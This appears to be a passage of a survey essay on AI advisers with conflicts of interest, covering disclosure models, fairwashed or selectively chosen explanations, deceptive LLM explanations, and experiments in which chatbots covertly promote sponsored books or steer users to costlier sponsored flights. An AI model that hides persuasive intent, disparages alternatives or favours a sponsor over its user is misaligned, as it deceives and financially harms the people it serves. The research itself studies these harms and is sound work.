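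Yachbes and Tardos then consider a simple rule for the AI. The AI shows the user the true list of answers and a decoy drawn at random from the same distribution, without telling her which is which. Each list is equally likely to be the true one, so she has no reason to refuse a yes wherever either list contains one. This rule guarantees the AI a certain score, so its best rule must score at least as high. Subtracting that score from the combined limit gives the formula.

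The formula gives an upper limit, and she may gain much less. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, as with the shopping assistant. Related facts can help her because the AI can't always mislead her about one without revealing something about another. In an example with six related facts, her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, or about 26%. The largest possible improvement is therefore between 26% and 50%, but Yachbes and Tardos don't determine the exact figure.

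They make quite restrictive assumptions, namely that every fact matters equally, the AI always prefers a yes, and it knows everything. Where several rules are equally good for the AI, they assume the one that is best for the user. The user also has only one adviser. Yachbes and Tardos describe a 2025 paper by Collina and colleagues in which she has several with different objectives. If some weighted mix of those objectives comes close to her own, competition among the advisers can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would. For example, one assistant might put too much weight on price and another too much on comfort. The condition would fail if every assistant earned a commission on sales, because any mix of their objectives would include the commission.

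### Claims the user can verify

Users do far better when advisers can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces models of this situation to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, and places them at the opposite extreme from cheap talk, where advisers can lie without penalty.

Suppose an inspector gives every hotel a certificate with a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common. Hotels may show travellers the certificate or withhold it. If they all withheld it, travellers would assume each scored 50, so every hotel above 50 would do better to show its certificate. Travellers would then realise that the remaining hotels average 25, and those above 25 would show theirs. This continues until only the worst hotel has nothing to gain by showing its certificate. Economists call this unravelling. Travellers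 learn every score, even though no hotel is trying to help them.

But unravelling depends on travellers knowing that the hotel has a certificate to show. If one hotel in five has never been inspected, travellers can't tell whether a silent hotel has a low score or no score, so hotels scoring below about 31 can benefit from staying silent. Even if every hotel has been inspected, those scoring below 20 will stay silent if showing the certificate costs a hotel as much as it would gain from 10 extra points.

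Travellers also need to be suspicious when a hotel doesn't disclose its inspection score. If half of them assume that such a hotel is average, hotels scoring below 33 will withhold their scores, and the unsuspicious travellers will overestimate those hotels by 33 points on average. An AI assistant can make this mistake easier, because a missing score is obvious in a comparison table but easy to overlook in a fluent paragraph.

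People also withhold information more readily than they lie. In the experiment in *Deceptive Communication*, senders with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. The receivers' decisions depended heavily on the wording.

### Users who think the goals are shared

A rational user who knows the adviser's motive can't lose on average by listening, because she can ignore the advice. A user who wrongly believes that the adviser shares her goal can. In the shopping example, she buys all 100 products and loses £400.

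Many people seem to believe advisers whose goals differ from their own. In *Information Asymmetry and Deception*, an investor chose how much money to send to another player, who then decided how to divide the proceeds. Only that player knew how much the money would be multiplied, and could tell the investor anything about it. Two thirds of the informed players sent false messages, and almost half of the investors believed what they were told.

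Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, add such people to the cheap-talk model. A share α of users take the adviser's message literally, and the adviser can't tell who they are. If there is no upper limit on the figures it can name, the adviser reports

message = truth + b/α

For the laptop shop, b is £50. If half of its customers are naive, the assistant adds £100 to every figure. The naive customers overspend by £100, while the others subtract £100 and learn what they should spend. The assistant doesn't add more because the naive customers are already spending £50 more than the shop wants. Averaged over all customers, the overspending is £50, the amount the shop wants.

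The sophisticated customers therefore benefit from the naive ones. They now get an exact figure instead of the three vague categories they got when everybody was sophisticated.

Educating users can do harm in this model. If a campaign reduces the naive share from a half to a quarter, the assistant adds £200 instead of £100, so each customer who is still naive overspends by twice as much. If the figures have an upper limit, such as the £1,500 in the laptop example, the assistant can't inflate the highest ones enough, so it sends exact messages only for lower figures. The fewer naive users there are, the smaller that lower range becomes, and the less the sophisticated users learn. Ottaviani and Squintani find that reducing the adviser's bias has no such drawback.

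These results describe what a strategic adviser would do after adjusting to its audience. A real campaign might do a lot of good before that happened, but only if it worked, which experiments on disclosure would need to test.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, use the same reasoning to explain why a government might force banks to separate the analysts who recommend shares from the colleagues who sell services to the companies that issue them. If all investors were rational, a bank would choose to separate them anyway, because a known conflict of interest only makes its advice less informative. When some investors believe whatever the analysts say, the conflict becomes profitable, and the bank may keep it unless the law requires separation.

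## Explanations given by a party with its own interests

In economic models of advice, the adviser sends a recommendation, a figure or a certificate, but real advisers usually give reasons too. Many designers of AI systems hope that reasons will help users tell good advice from bad. But the provider normally supplies the explanation, and a provider with its own interests may prefer that the user doesn't find out why the machine decided as it did.

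*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the explanation to be as revealing as possible, as when an engineer debugs a model or a company develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the giver and the receiver of the explanation have opposing interests. The standard example is a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants an explanation that would help her contest the decision, and the bank wants one that she can't contest.

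Bordt and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers mostly think about the cooperative situation, while the legal debate about a right to explanation is mostly about the adversarial one. They wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and they worried that lawmakers would rely on tools researchers had built for a different purpose.

Few relationships are entirely adversarial. A bank makes money from people who repay, so it has good reason to tell an applicant that she would qualify if she cleared her credit card debt. But their interests conflict over particular facts, such as whether the bank's model penalises her neighbourhood.

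The argument concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision without examining the model's internal workings. Feature attributions assign each fact about a person a share of the responsibility for a decision, for example indicating that her low income counted heavily against her. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind. Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning €10,000 more.

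Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility among dozens of interacting facts. Many explanations therefore fit the same decision about equally well. The provider picks one, and the recipient sees only that one. She can't show that it is wrong, because no correct explanation exists to compare it with.

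### How a bank can choose its reasons

A made-up loan shows how much freedom this gives the bank. Suppose it scores each applicant by the formula

score = income in thousands of pounds − 2 × default rate in the applicant's district, in per cent

and lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant earns £30,000 and lives in a district where 10% of borrowers default. She scores 10, and the bank refuses her. If most people in the district belong to one ethnic minority, she may want to complain about the second term.

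A bank explaining why it refused a woman a loan can first choose the method of explanation. A counterfactual method could produce any of three statements: she would have got the loan if she had earned £10,000 more, if she had been in a district with a default rate of 5%, or if she had earned £5,000 more in a district with a rate of 7.5%. All three are true, but only the first leaves out the district.

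Real models allow a far wider choice of explanations. Using a standard dataset with 20 facts about each German borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. They also applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE attributed most of it to capital gains.

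After choosing a method, the bank has to set its parameters. Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so somebody must define "smallest". An applicant might be approved if she earned £10,000 more or moved to a district with a default rate 5 percentage points lower. If £1,000 of income counts as one step and a percentage point counts as three, the income change takes 10 steps and moving takes 15, so the method reports her income. If a percentage point counts as one step, moving takes only 5 steps and the method reports her district.

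The bank also chooses the model, and two models that make nearly the same decisions can have quite different explanations. The explanations depend on the exact shape of the decision boundary, which separates the applicants a model accepts from those it refuses. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on data about diabetes patients. The models agreed in 94% of cases, but even where they agreed, their explanations could differ considerably. Among the German borrowers, fewer than half of one model's counterfactual explanations for a typical person also worked for another model of similar accuracy.

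In a further test, they trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, so it learned nothing useful. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so a patient or doctor who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model was worthless.

Finally, some methods compare the applicant with a reference group, which the bank can choose. For a simple score like this one, SHAP gives each fact the following share of the responsibility:

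contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value in the reference group)

Suppose the bank's customers earn £40,000 on average and live in districts with an average default rate of 4%. Compared with them, the applicant loses 10 points for her income and 12 for her district. But the bank could reasonably compare her with other applicants from her own district, who earn £38,000 on average. She then loses 8 points for her income and none for her district, because everyone in the comparison lives there. The bank can truthfully state in its letter that, compared with similar applicants, only her income counted against her.

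A regulator might fix the method, the parameters and the reference group in advance, much as accounting rules limit how a company can report its profits. The rules would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would stop the bank from looking at several explanations and sending the most convenient one. Bordt and colleagues doubt that sensible defaults exist for all of these choices. Even if a regulator imposed defaults anyway, the bank could still train several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations under the required method looked best.

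One advantage of counterfactual explanations is that the applicant can eventually test them. If she returns with £10,000 more and the bank refuses her again, she knows that the explanation was false or that the bank has changed its model. But that test could take years, and it wouldn't reveal the role of her district.

Bordt and colleagues argue that people trust an expert's explanations when they can test those explanations and will deal with the expert again, which gives the expert something to lose by misleading them. A bank may never deal again with an applicant whose loan it refuses, so it may have less to lose by giving a misleading explanation.

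They object only to some uses of explanations, and they think post-hoc methods are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where people can try several methods and learn from the differences. Even then, an explanation can only include what is in the data. If a medical model's data includes patients' ages but not whether they smoke, a method may give age as the reason for a diagnosis when the real cause was smoking.

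### Fairwashing

A company can automate the search for a flattering explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company with an unfair model fears an audit, so it looks for a simple set of rules that imitates the model's decisions but treats groups more equally, and presents those rules as the explanation.

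The standard way to judge such an imitation is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the real model. Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The researchers' program, LaundryML, searches for lists of rules with a low value of

(1 − β) × share of cases that differ + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The program's user sets β, which puts more emphasis on looking fair as it rises, and λ, which favours shorter lists as it rises. The program produces many candidate lists, and the company can pick among them. Using census income data and criminal records from Florida, the researchers obtained rules that closely imitated an unfair model but were considerably less unfair.

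High fidelity can conceal a lot of unfairness, especially towards a small group. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority, and it approves 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority. An imitation that turns 20 of the minority's refusals into approvals, and otherwise copies every decision, approves 60% of both groups. Its fidelity is 98%, and the unfairness has vanished. If the two groups were the same size, an imitation would have to change 100 decisions to do this, and its fidelity would fall to 90%. (These are the best cases for the bank. A short list of rules may not be able to change exactly the decisions it wants.)

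Testing a fairwashed explanation on new applicants may not expose it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that their fairwashed explanations also fitted decisions about people outside the group used to build them, and could even carry over to other models. They suggest that auditors calculate how fair or unfair an explanation could look while still closely matching the model's decisions. If the range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair.

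In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, matching every one of a model's decisions, and still mislead. Their proof uses two facts about people that always go together. For example, if everyone from a minority lives in one district and nobody else does, refusing the minority and refusing the district produce identical decisions. A bank that refuses applicants because they belong to the minority can say it refuses them because of their district, and nobody could disprove this from the bank's past decisions.

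### How selected explanations affect people

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students who had some familiarity with bail decisions, in which American judges decide whether to free a defendant until trial. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model ought to use. They most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court.

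The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students most wanted it to consider. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
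|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the facts they wanted | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations could imitate the model without mentioning race or gender because other facts about a defendant partly reveal them. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most still took the absence of race from an explanation as a sign that the model didn't use it. When an explanation mentioned race and gender, the students were as suspicious as the people who saw the real rules.

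Each group had only about ten people, so one answer changes a group's figure by around ten percentage points. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is much harder to attribute to chance. The participants were also students, not judges, although judges may be no better at reading machine-generated sets of rules.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found something similar with larger groups and everyday participants. People judged incomes, the risk that offenders would reoffend, and whether pieces of text were biased or toxic. Everyone working on a task saw predictions from the same AI model, but the researchers had altered some of the explanations. One set of alterations made people's decisions significantly less fair to particular groups.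 Another set, intended to help, improved decisions in most of the tasks. People generally noticed nothing unusual about either set. As with robots that plan around a user's trust, the same knowledge of human behaviour can be used to help people or to manipulate them.

An explanation can mislead even when every detail in it is accurate. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) take the term "trust junk" from Wall and colleagues. It refers to material that designers add to a display to increase trust, although it has no meaningful connection with how the model works. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, they tested it with a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass.

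Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether they would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus short profiles of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others.

The information was true but did not reveal the model's rule. Predicting that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% was less impressive than it sounds. The profiles of similar candidates showed whether those people had actually passed but not what the model had predicted for them, which helped conceal that it predicted every Black man would fail. The charts covered test scores and grades, which implied that the model used them.

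Participants with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, while the group with the least information averaged 16.8. They were also more satisfied with the explanation. Of their mistakes, 89% came from following the model, compared with 75% in the other groups.

The effect on judgments of fairness was weaker. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with extra information rated the model as fairer across races, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.9. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing.

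The experiment by Correll and colleagues shows that a provider could mislead users without telling them anything false, which would make the practice difficult to prohibit with a rule against false statements. It doesn't show that longer explanations always make people trust a model more, because the researchers designed the display as an extreme case and didn't include a group that received useful detail, such as the model's predictions broken down by race and gender.

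### Arguments for wrong answers

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. These explanations are often closer to a lawyer's argument than to an account of how the model reached its answer, since the model can start from the conclusion and generate reasons to support it.

For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, generate explanations by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", whether or not the verdict was correct. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

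This first version of the study reports 1,192 participants, but that figure combines people who rated news headlines with people who rated trivia. The main results come from the headlines, so the published version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, reports 589 participants. The trivia may also have had problems. The 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, although flight recorders are in fact orange.

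For the headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by verdicts without explanations, but trust did not significantly change the added effect of explanations. A high score on a test of reflective thinking did not protect people either.

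Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This result is less secure because they had not registered the comparison in advance and the measure may favour deception. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If people usually start out closer to the truth, deceptive explanations can shift their ratings further even if they are no more persuasive.

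Deceptive explanations were less effective for false headlines when they were logically invalid, meaning that their claims, even when true, did not support the verdict. Belief in these headlines was 0.35 points lower than with valid deceptive explanations. For true headlines, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot faulty reasoning. That would presumably help against careless deception, but a provider could respond by using only valid arguments with false or selective premises.

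In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) examined whether people still trust an AI system when it argues for wrong answers to exam-style questions. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 questions, 30 of which the AI answered wrongly, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. They also gave the main reason for each rating, which was the AI's explanation in about 65% of cases.

In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. This comparison probably makes explanations look somewhat worse than they are, because participants who spot an error are likely to give their own knowledge as the reason. Across all the questions, people trusted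 right answers more than wrong ones by roughly 0.4 points.

On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more. The explanations therefore seem to have had the most influence on the questions people were least able to judge themselves.

### Explanations that users can check

A defender of explanations could reply that these experiments gave people few ways to check the explanations. The law students couldn't try the bail model on a new defendant, and Danry's participants had no sources to consult. An explanation might work much better if it made mistakes easy to find, just as an arithmetic error is easier to find when the steps are shown.

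*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI systems perform better together because most don't help the person verify the answer. The paper proposes a measure of how well a justification helps users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving on this measure requires suitable information from outside the model, not just more fluent reasoning.

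*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment that separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a language model's answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two ways to help people check an AI's answer about a document. Some participants saw the relevant passages, and others saw an explanation by a language model. A third group had only the document. Both kinds of help made checking faster without making it less accurate. But people with explanations accepted more of the AI's answers than those who had only the document, and people with passages accepted fewer.

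The most favourable recent evidence comes from fact-checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises a study in which people judged an AI system's verdicts with access to the underlying evidence. Explanations did not increase overreliance on the system compared with no explanation, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This is an exception to the earlier results, apparently because participants could look at the evidence as well as the explanation.

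However, people don't always use the means of checking that they have. The same study found that participants who reported relying more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who relied on it less turned to the evidence. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants accepted a chatbot's answers without checking them, even though they had fact-checking tools. Others tried to check an answer by asking the same chatbot.

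A simple calculation shows why trust and checking tend to work against each other. If p is the chance that a recommendation is bad for the user, L is what she would save by discovering this, and c is the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

A traveller who thinks there is a 30% chance that a recommended hotel costs £20 more than an equally good one would save £6 on average by checking. That is worth doing if it takes a few minutes that she values at £2. If the assistant's confident explanation persuades her that the chance is only 5%, the expected saving falls to £1, which is less than her time is worth, so she stops checking. A provider can also discourage her from checking by making the comparison slower, as giving her a page of reasons to read probably does. Showing the prices in one place would make it faster.

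Like most calibration experiments, these tested ordinary mistakes, not errors that benefited the provider. They are good evidence that checking can expose a false claim, but an adviser may be able to serve its own interests without making false claims.

### Who selects the evidence and who tests the system

A holiday assistant could recommend a sponsor's hotel and link to evidence that the pool is heated, guests liked the breakfast and the station is six minutes away. The traveller could verify every claim and still not learn that a cheaper hotel next door offers the same things, because the assistant, like the prosecutor in the model of Bayesian persuasion, chooses what to investigate.

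Giving the recipient some control over what is explained may help a lot. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model by asking for explanations from different angles, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one said they would trust it. Six people are too few to establish much, and these students already knew what a bad bail model might do. Someone who doesn't think to ask about race or commissions benefits less from this kind of control.

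The user also depends on whoever answers her questions. If the provider's own software produces the answers, the provider can also choose the method and reference group for each one. Bordt and colleagues therefore want an outside examiner to test the system instead of its explanations. To find out whether a bank's explanations are related to its decisions, an examiner must be able to submit applications and see the results. An examiner with that access might as well look for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations.

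Participants saw eight predictions from Correll's bar-exam model and pages of detail without working out the model's rule. An examiner could discover most of the rule much more easily by submitting profiles herself. If she submitted a Black man's profile, then changed "man" to "woman" and submitted it again, the prediction would switch from fail to pass. Changing his race instead would have the same effect, so she would need only three submissions.

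A single comparison would not expose discrimination in most models. A bank that uses an applicant's district as a substitute for race would treat two applications identically if they differed only in race. To detect this, an examiner would have to compare approval rates across a large set of realistic applicants. The examiner should choose the set, since the bank could pick one that made its decisions look fair. The applicants should be realistic because a provider can change how a model treats unusual made-up cases without affecting its real customers.

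A traveller can't run such a test on her assistant because she sees only the recommendations it gives her. An examiner could ask for hotels on behalf of hundreds of imaginary travellers and check how often the assistant recommends a hotel that pays commission over a cheaper one of the same quality. Customers could do some of this without the provider's permission by pooling the recommendations they have received.

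Bordt and colleagues admit it is still unclear how much an examiner can establish by submitting cases. Access to the source code and training data would allow more powerful tests, but checking a system built by a large team takes staff and money that many examiners lack. Even with full access, the examiner may struggle to show that the provider chose one reasonable design over another for a bad reason.

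For high-stakes decisions, the alternative is to require a model simple enough for people to read. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to leave less room for manipulation, although they knew of no research that had tested this with a provider who wanted to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment offers a little supporting evidence. The bail model was itself a list of rules, and fewer than one in ten of the students who could read those rules would have deployed it.

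## Persuasive interfaces and sponsored recommendations

A provider can also influence users' choices through the design of the product. In *Persuasive Technology* (2003), the psychologist B. J. Fogg wrote that a computer can persuade people as a tool that makes an action easier, a medium that lets them experience a situation, or a social actor that praises and encourages them. Fogg thought computers had some advantages over human persuaders, because they can repeat a request indefinitely and they control how the user can respond. For example, a customer can interrupt or question a salesman, but can respond to a pop-up only by pressing the buttons it has.

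Many of Fogg's examples were worthy, such as helping people stop smoking. Later researchers studied designs that work against the user, often called dark patterns. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 Americans a dubious identity-theft protection plan. Given a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. A mildly manipulative design, which marked acceptance as the recommended option and made declining slightly harder, raised this to 25.8%. An aggressive design, which made people go through several more screens to decline, raised it to 41.9%. Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company could use the mild one to more than double its sales without annoying its customers.

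### When the adviser is also the seller

Search engines have sold advertising for decades, but their ads mostly sit in separate slots. Users can scroll past them, block them or learn to recognise them, although many people still struggle to recognise them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that in a conversation, the same model answers the question and chooses which products to mention and how to describe them.

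Users also tell a chatbot much more than they tell a search engine. A traveller who would type only "hotel Lisbon" into a search engine might tell an assistant that she is exhausted, is bringing her elderly mother and slept badly on her last trip. Those details give the assistant much of what it needs to tailor a sales pitch to her, and language models are quite good at using such material. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing others' perceptions, attitudes and behaviour.

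*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for auctions in which advertisers bid repeatedly, while a model writes its answer, to get their own content into the next few words. The resulting answer would have no separate advertisement for the user to skip.

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

Salvi and colleagues tested how much difference a persuasive chatbot makes. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Some participants used a search engine, while others talked to one of five AI models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

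The search engine put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. In the mildest chat version, the model retrieved five books at a time and showed the sponsored one first, with its ordinary description. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. People using one of these versions read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In another version, the researchers told the model to hide its intent.

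| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
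| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. Telling the model to persuade made a very large difference. The five models did not differ significantly, so a company could probably get this effect from any leading model of the time.

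The researchers then used three other AI models to code the transcripts for how the models had persuaded readers. The persuasive models praised sponsored books more warmly, linked them to the reader's tastes, and described them at greater length, by 67 words on average. They also talked down the alternatives, and caveats or warnings were 55 percentage points more common for unsponsored books. Demonstrably false praise was rare and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

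Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model gave more caveats about the other books and described them less enthusiastically. The models chose these tactics in response to each reader, so the link may not be causal. But it suggests that a rule against exaggerating a sponsor's merits would miss much of the problem, because a model can also sell one book by underselling four others.

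The 5.7-point difference in sponsored choices between the labelled and unlabelled versions was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the results are compatible with labels having no effect or reducing sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, perhaps because the label marked the book as sponsored but did not change the sales pitch.

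### What users notice

Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The score in the table is the share of the books each person named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no favouritism. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias under open persuasion, and 14.6% under hidden persuasion. But most of those who noticed bias could identify the right books, about 80% of the time under open persuasion and 68% under hidden persuasion.

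Hiding the intent lowered the sponsor's sales by about 20 points and halved the detection score. A company with a reputation to protect might well accept that trade-off, since it would still sell sponsored books almost twice as often as the search engine did.

People can also notice a product in a chatbot's answer without realising that it is an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot to write stories, plan meals and draft cover letters, believing that the researchers were studying its personality. For some of them, the software guessed their interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and had the model work it into the answer, on average about eight times per conversation. Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who received these ads noticed products or brands, depending on the group, but fewer thought of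 them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions."

Tang and colleagues showed some of these participants a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an ad. About half said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot, which was promoting the products, to remove or explain the ads.

In a user study, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged a smaller model's answers and scored them lower in every category when they contained ads. The two tests used different measures, and the user study had only about 30 people for each combination of model and condition, but a provider that relied on user ratings would have had no reason to remove the ads. When participants learned about the practice, many called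 it manipulative or intrusive.

### Whether the readers were worse off

After choosing a book, participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. People who had talked to a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who had used the search engine, although they were no more confident that the book suited them and no likelier to expect to read it. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the retail price, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

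Salvi and colleagues take the unchanged keep rate as a sign that the models really convinced people. If people had merely given in to pressure from a chatbot, they should have exchanged the book for cash when offered the chance. That reasoning seems right, but it doesn't show that the persuasion was harmless.

Persuasion can make a person value a book more without making the book better for her. Someone who has just read a glowing, personal recommendation will value the book more when she decides whether to keep it or take cash. Her choice therefore measures what she believed after reading the sales pitch that the researchers wanted to evaluate.

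The test would probably also have missed a moderate loss among the readers who changed their choice because of active persuasion. Compared with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, active persuasion changed the choices of about 34 people in every 100. With 400 people in each group and about 35% keeping the book, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 9 percentage points in the keep rate, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. If only the redirected readers were worse off, their keep rate would have had to fall from 35% to about 8% to cause a drop that large.

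The decision after debriefing is more informative, because by then people knew which books the chatbot had been promoting. The keep rate fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. Only about a third of people had kept the book in the first place, so roughly one in seven of them changed their mind. They may have decided they didn't want the book, or they may have been annoyed at the chatbot's promotion. The experiment can't separate these reasons.

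Choosing the sponsored books at random probably kept the harm low. Every book the chatbot offered matched the reader's request and was free to her, and the sponsored one was no worse than the others on average. In terms of the earlier calculation about stakes, the sponsor's interest often conflicted with the reader's, but each conflict did her little harm. The people most harmed may have been those who wrote the other books, which the models disparaged for no reason.

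Real sponsors don't buy their places at random. An auction that gives weight to relevance might select products that suit users better than average. Commission might instead attract the seller with the largest margin to share, whose product could be overpriced. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect about a third of its users. How much that hurts them depends on which products it recommends, and nobody has yet tested this with mortgages or medical treatment.

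### Models that favour the company

Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler instruction in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and suggested in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) that they prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much but was otherwise equal.

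Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%). This difference makes some sense because the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less, but she still gets nothing for it.

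To find out what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth and fitted this formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's. Most models had a fairly high baseline and gave some weight to the user's money. The size of the commission had a less consistent effect, although models that nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to respond to it. So these models mostly seem to have followed a suggestion to favour the sponsor, with some allowance for people who couldn't afford it, rather than adding a multiple of the commission to each option's score as the holiday assistant does. Even when the user had only enough money for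 the cheaper ticket, models recommended the expensive one about 21% of the time.

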